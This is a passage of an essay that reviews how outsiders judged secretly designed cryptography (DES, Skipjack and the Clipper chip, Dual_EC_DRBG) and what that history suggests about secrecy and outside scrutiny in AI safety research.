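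The secrecy harmed outsiders. In 1988 a researcher used some of the same ideas to attack a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. NTT's designers could have built a stronger cipher if they had known what IBM knew in 1974. NSA may have seen the weaker cipher as a benefit, since Coppersmith says the secrecy was meant to preserve an American advantage.

#### The complaint about the key

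Besides the S-boxes, critics objected to the length of the DES key. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and a large enough machine could try them all. According to *Breaking DES*, Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Most participants at a 1976 workshop thought a machine would cost $10 million to $12 million but take between six months and ten years to try every key.

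The Senate committee reported that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. Most of the scientists the committee consulted expected DES to be adequate for at least five to ten years. They were probably right, but DES was used for much longer than that. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* reports that by 1998 a purpose-built machine could test 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take about nine days. Banks were still using DES, and Diffie (1998) expected it to stay in use for decades because people had invested so much in the equipment.

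The critics could make this complaint without inside information, because they knew the length of the key and could estimate the price of chips. They turned out to have a much better case than the people who suspected the S-boxes.

### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would give the public strong encryption that the police could still unlock. Before two chips exchanged any data, each would send an extra field containing a locked copy of the key for that conversation. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of what was needed to unlock the copy.

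The chip used Skipjack, a secret cipher from the NSA. To reassure the public, the government invited 11 experts to study Skipjack in confidence and report their conclusions. Six declined. If they declined because they distrusted the project, the five who accepted were more favorable to it than the 11 invited. One of the five, Walter Tuchman, had led IBM's work on DES. Another, David Maher, worked for AT&T, where he was already fitting the chip into a new secure telephone.

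In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) explained clearly what they had and hadn't done to evaluate NSA's SKIPJACK cipher. They met for three days in June and three in July, and worked separately in between. A full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how NSA had designed and tested the cipher. NSA had assigned dozens of people to break it, and many had spent at least a year trying. The reviewers also ran some tests of their own on NSA's computer, and NSA staff helped program them.

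The panel found no significant risk that anyone would discover a shortcut for breaking Skipjack. Trying every key wouldn't be practical soon either. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, and each extra bit doubles the work. If computing costs halved every 18 months, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before Skipjack was as cheap to break as DES was in 1993. The panel added that the cipher would be just as strong if everyone knew how it worked.

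#### What Blaze found

In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls that NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found. Those terms were better than the ones OpenAI gave Transluce.

Blaze couldn't see the cipher, so he examined how the chip stopped users from sending a useless escrow field. The chip's check was weak enough to defeat by trial and error, so users could keep the strong encryption while preventing the police from decrypting their messages. The New York Times reported this on its front page in 1994.

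The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the bureau of standards, pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw didn't expose anyone's messages. NIST also said the designers had known that a determined user could defeat the escrow feature. It quoted Blaze's remark that his method could take 28 minutes, too long to set up a telephone call. These points were fair, but Clipper was built to give police access.

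NSA briefed Brickell and colleagues on the escrow system, and they warned that the security of the messages depended on every component. They postponed judgement of the system to a later report because parts of it were unfinished. But someone who read only their three conclusions could easily have believed that the five experts had approved all of Clipper, when they had approved only one part. Blaze thinks the project would have failed even with a better escrow mechanism, because the database of keys would have attracted thieves and because software was making encryption cheap while Clipper required a special chip.

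#### The cipher in public

The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher in June 1998. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) said this would let companies make compatible products. In *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*, Schneier (1998) explained that the NSA wanted software versions and could get them only by releasing the cipher.

Public researchers made their first observations within a day of the publication of Skipjack's description, after several hours' work, according to Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*. The most important result used differences that can never occur. An attacker can rule out any trial key that produces one of them. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) used this method to attack 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds in about 2⁷⁸ steps,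 compared with 2⁸⁰ for trying every key. That is only about four times faster, and the method didn't extend directly to the full cipher.

The panel had therefore been right about the question it answered. But the same researchers found that with three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations removed, a personal computer could break it in seconds. NSA may have judged the design very precisely, or it may have left a small safety margin. Readers could not tell which from the panel's phrase "no significant risk."

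### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. Dual_EC_DRBG is a procedure for generating random numbers. NIST and two other standards bodies adopted it, although it was slower than the alternatives and its output was less random (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015, *Dual EC*).

Its calculations use two fixed constants, *P* and *Q*. A simplified version, which uses ordinary powers in place of the real mathematics, shows why it matters who chose them. Every result in this version is a remainder after division by 23.

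Suppose every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The designer picks *Q* = 5 and a secret number, 3, and sets *P* = 5³, which gives 10. If the generator's hidden number is 7, it outputs *Q*⁷, which is 17, and replaces the hidden number with *P*⁷, which is 14. A user sees only the 17, but the designer can cube it to get 14, because *P* is the cube of *Q* and so *P*⁷ is the cube of *Q*⁷. The designer then knows the new hidden number and can predict every later output. Somebody who sees only the constants 5 and 10 could find the secret 3 by trial in this example, but not with numbers of realistic size.

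According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, an attacker with the secret number needs only 32 bytes of output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson announced this problem publicly at a conference in 2007. Others had noticed the danger earlier, and someone had raised it at a standards meeting, but they hadn't drawn public attention to it.

Shumow and Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants might have kept such a number, but they couldn't show that anyone had. Stronger evidence came in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the generator was part of a systematic NSA effort to weaken security products. Experts still word the conclusion carefully. Niederhagen, for example, writes in *Dual EC* that NSA was "most likely" responsible. The practical damage is harder to estimate because, as Project Bullrun found, the weakness was easier to exploit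 in some products than in others.

Designers can reduce this kind of suspicion by showing how they chose their constants, but a plausible explanation isn't always enough. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) studies an attacker who secretly knows that some constants are weak, and finds that how hard sabotage is depends on which explanations the public will accept. Suppose one constant in a million is weak, and the attacker can think of two million respectable ways to generate a constant. The chance that at least one of these methods produces a weak constant is about 86%, and if one does, the attacker can publish the explanation for that method alone.

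### How outsiders did

The table compares the outsiders' judgements with what later emerged.

| Case | What outsiders could examine | What they thought | What emerged | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Nothing | Researchers at Stanford and MIT were first | GCHQ was first, by its own account | 27 years from Ellis's idea |
| DES S-boxes | The full cipher without its design criteria | Many suspected a trapdoor | IBM had strengthened them | 13 years from adoption |
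| DES key | Its length | Critics thought it too short | It lasted for years, but not as long as people used it | About 20 years |
| Skipjack | A sealed chip and the panel's report | Many distrusted it | The cipher held up, but the escrow check was weak | 5 years for the cipher, 1 for the escrow |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The full standard, but not how anyone chose the constants | Its designer could have a trapdoor | NSA most likely did | 6 years from the public warning |

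Outsiders learned fastest when they had something to test. Blaze needed a card to test and permission to publish, and the first public analysis of Skipjack took a day. Waiting for secret work to be disclosed took much longer, usually longer than a donor can wait. MIRI, for example, announced its secret programme in 2018 and had given up on most of it by 2020.

Researchers had the complete specification of Dual_EC_DRBG and could run it as often as they liked, but they couldn't find out by testing it whether somebody at NSA knew a secret number. Similarly, an outsider who tests an AI model may find bad behaviour but won't learn from the tests what the company already knew about it.

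DES and Dual_EC_DRBG are the most instructive pair, because NSA was involved in both and nobody would explain how the constants were chosen. Critics suspected a trapdoor in each, wrongly for DES and apparently rightly for Dual_EC_DRBG. Even at the time, the evidence against Dual_EC_DRBG was stronger. Its critics could describe exactly how a trapdoor would work, which those who suspected the DES S-boxes could not. It was also worse than rival generators, so there was little honest reason to choose it.

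Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of secretly designed standards are sabotaged, and that all of the sabotaged standards and half of the honest ones have unexplained constants. Finding unexplained constants then raises the probability of sabotage only to 33%. Suppose also that, among standards with unexplained constants, 80% of the sabotaged ones and 5% of the honest ones allow a specific trapdoor and perform badly. A standard with all these faults has an 89% chance of being sabotaged.

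NSA's good track record would have misled people who relied on it. Coppersmith's 1994 paper made NSA look more trustworthy than its critics had supposed, but anyone who concluded that NSA's unexplained numbers were generally harmless would have been badly prepared for Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

Cryptographers mostly agree about what counts as breaking a cipher. An attack succeeds if it recovers the key or the message with less work than trying every key, so everyone understood the result when Biham and colleagues compared 2⁷⁸ steps with 2⁸⁰. AI safety has few measures like this. In 2016, MIRI's reviewers read the same proof and disagreed about whether it would ever help anyone.

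People can also attack a cipher as soon as they have it. A method for supervising AI systems far more capable than people can't be tested on such systems yet because they don't exist, so researchers test it on weaker systems and argue about whether the results will carry over. If a company had released such a method on the day NSA released Skipjack, outsiders could have found mistakes in the reasoning by the next morning but might still not know whether the method worked.

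Some safety research is much closer to cryptography than MIRI's search for new foundations is. A filter meant to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions either withstands a particular attack or doesn't, and outsiders can try the attack today. The record of ciphers is therefore a better guide to that kind of work.

NSA was also large enough for its own staff to replace some of the outside scrutiny that secrecy removed. Few safety organisations could assign dozens of people to attack one design, and a nonprofit with a few dozen staff can't. Skipjack is therefore weak evidence that a small secretive group will get its work right. It is better evidence about a large AI company, but only if the company pays people to break its safety methods and listens when they succeed.

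Another advantage DES had over unpublished research is that outsiders could study it for years, even though they didn't know the reasons behind its design. They worked out several of IBM's design criteria from the S-boxes alone. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* quotes the view that DES did more than anything else to stimulate public cryptanalysis, because researchers finally had an algorithm to study.

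The cases people know about are also a biased sample. GCHQ chose to reveal a success, and NSA declassified Skipjack because it wanted companies to use the cipher. An agency has much less reason to declassify a project that took ten years and produced nothing. If GCHQ had several such failures in the 1970s, its record was worse than the story of public-key encryption suggests, and outsiders may never find out.
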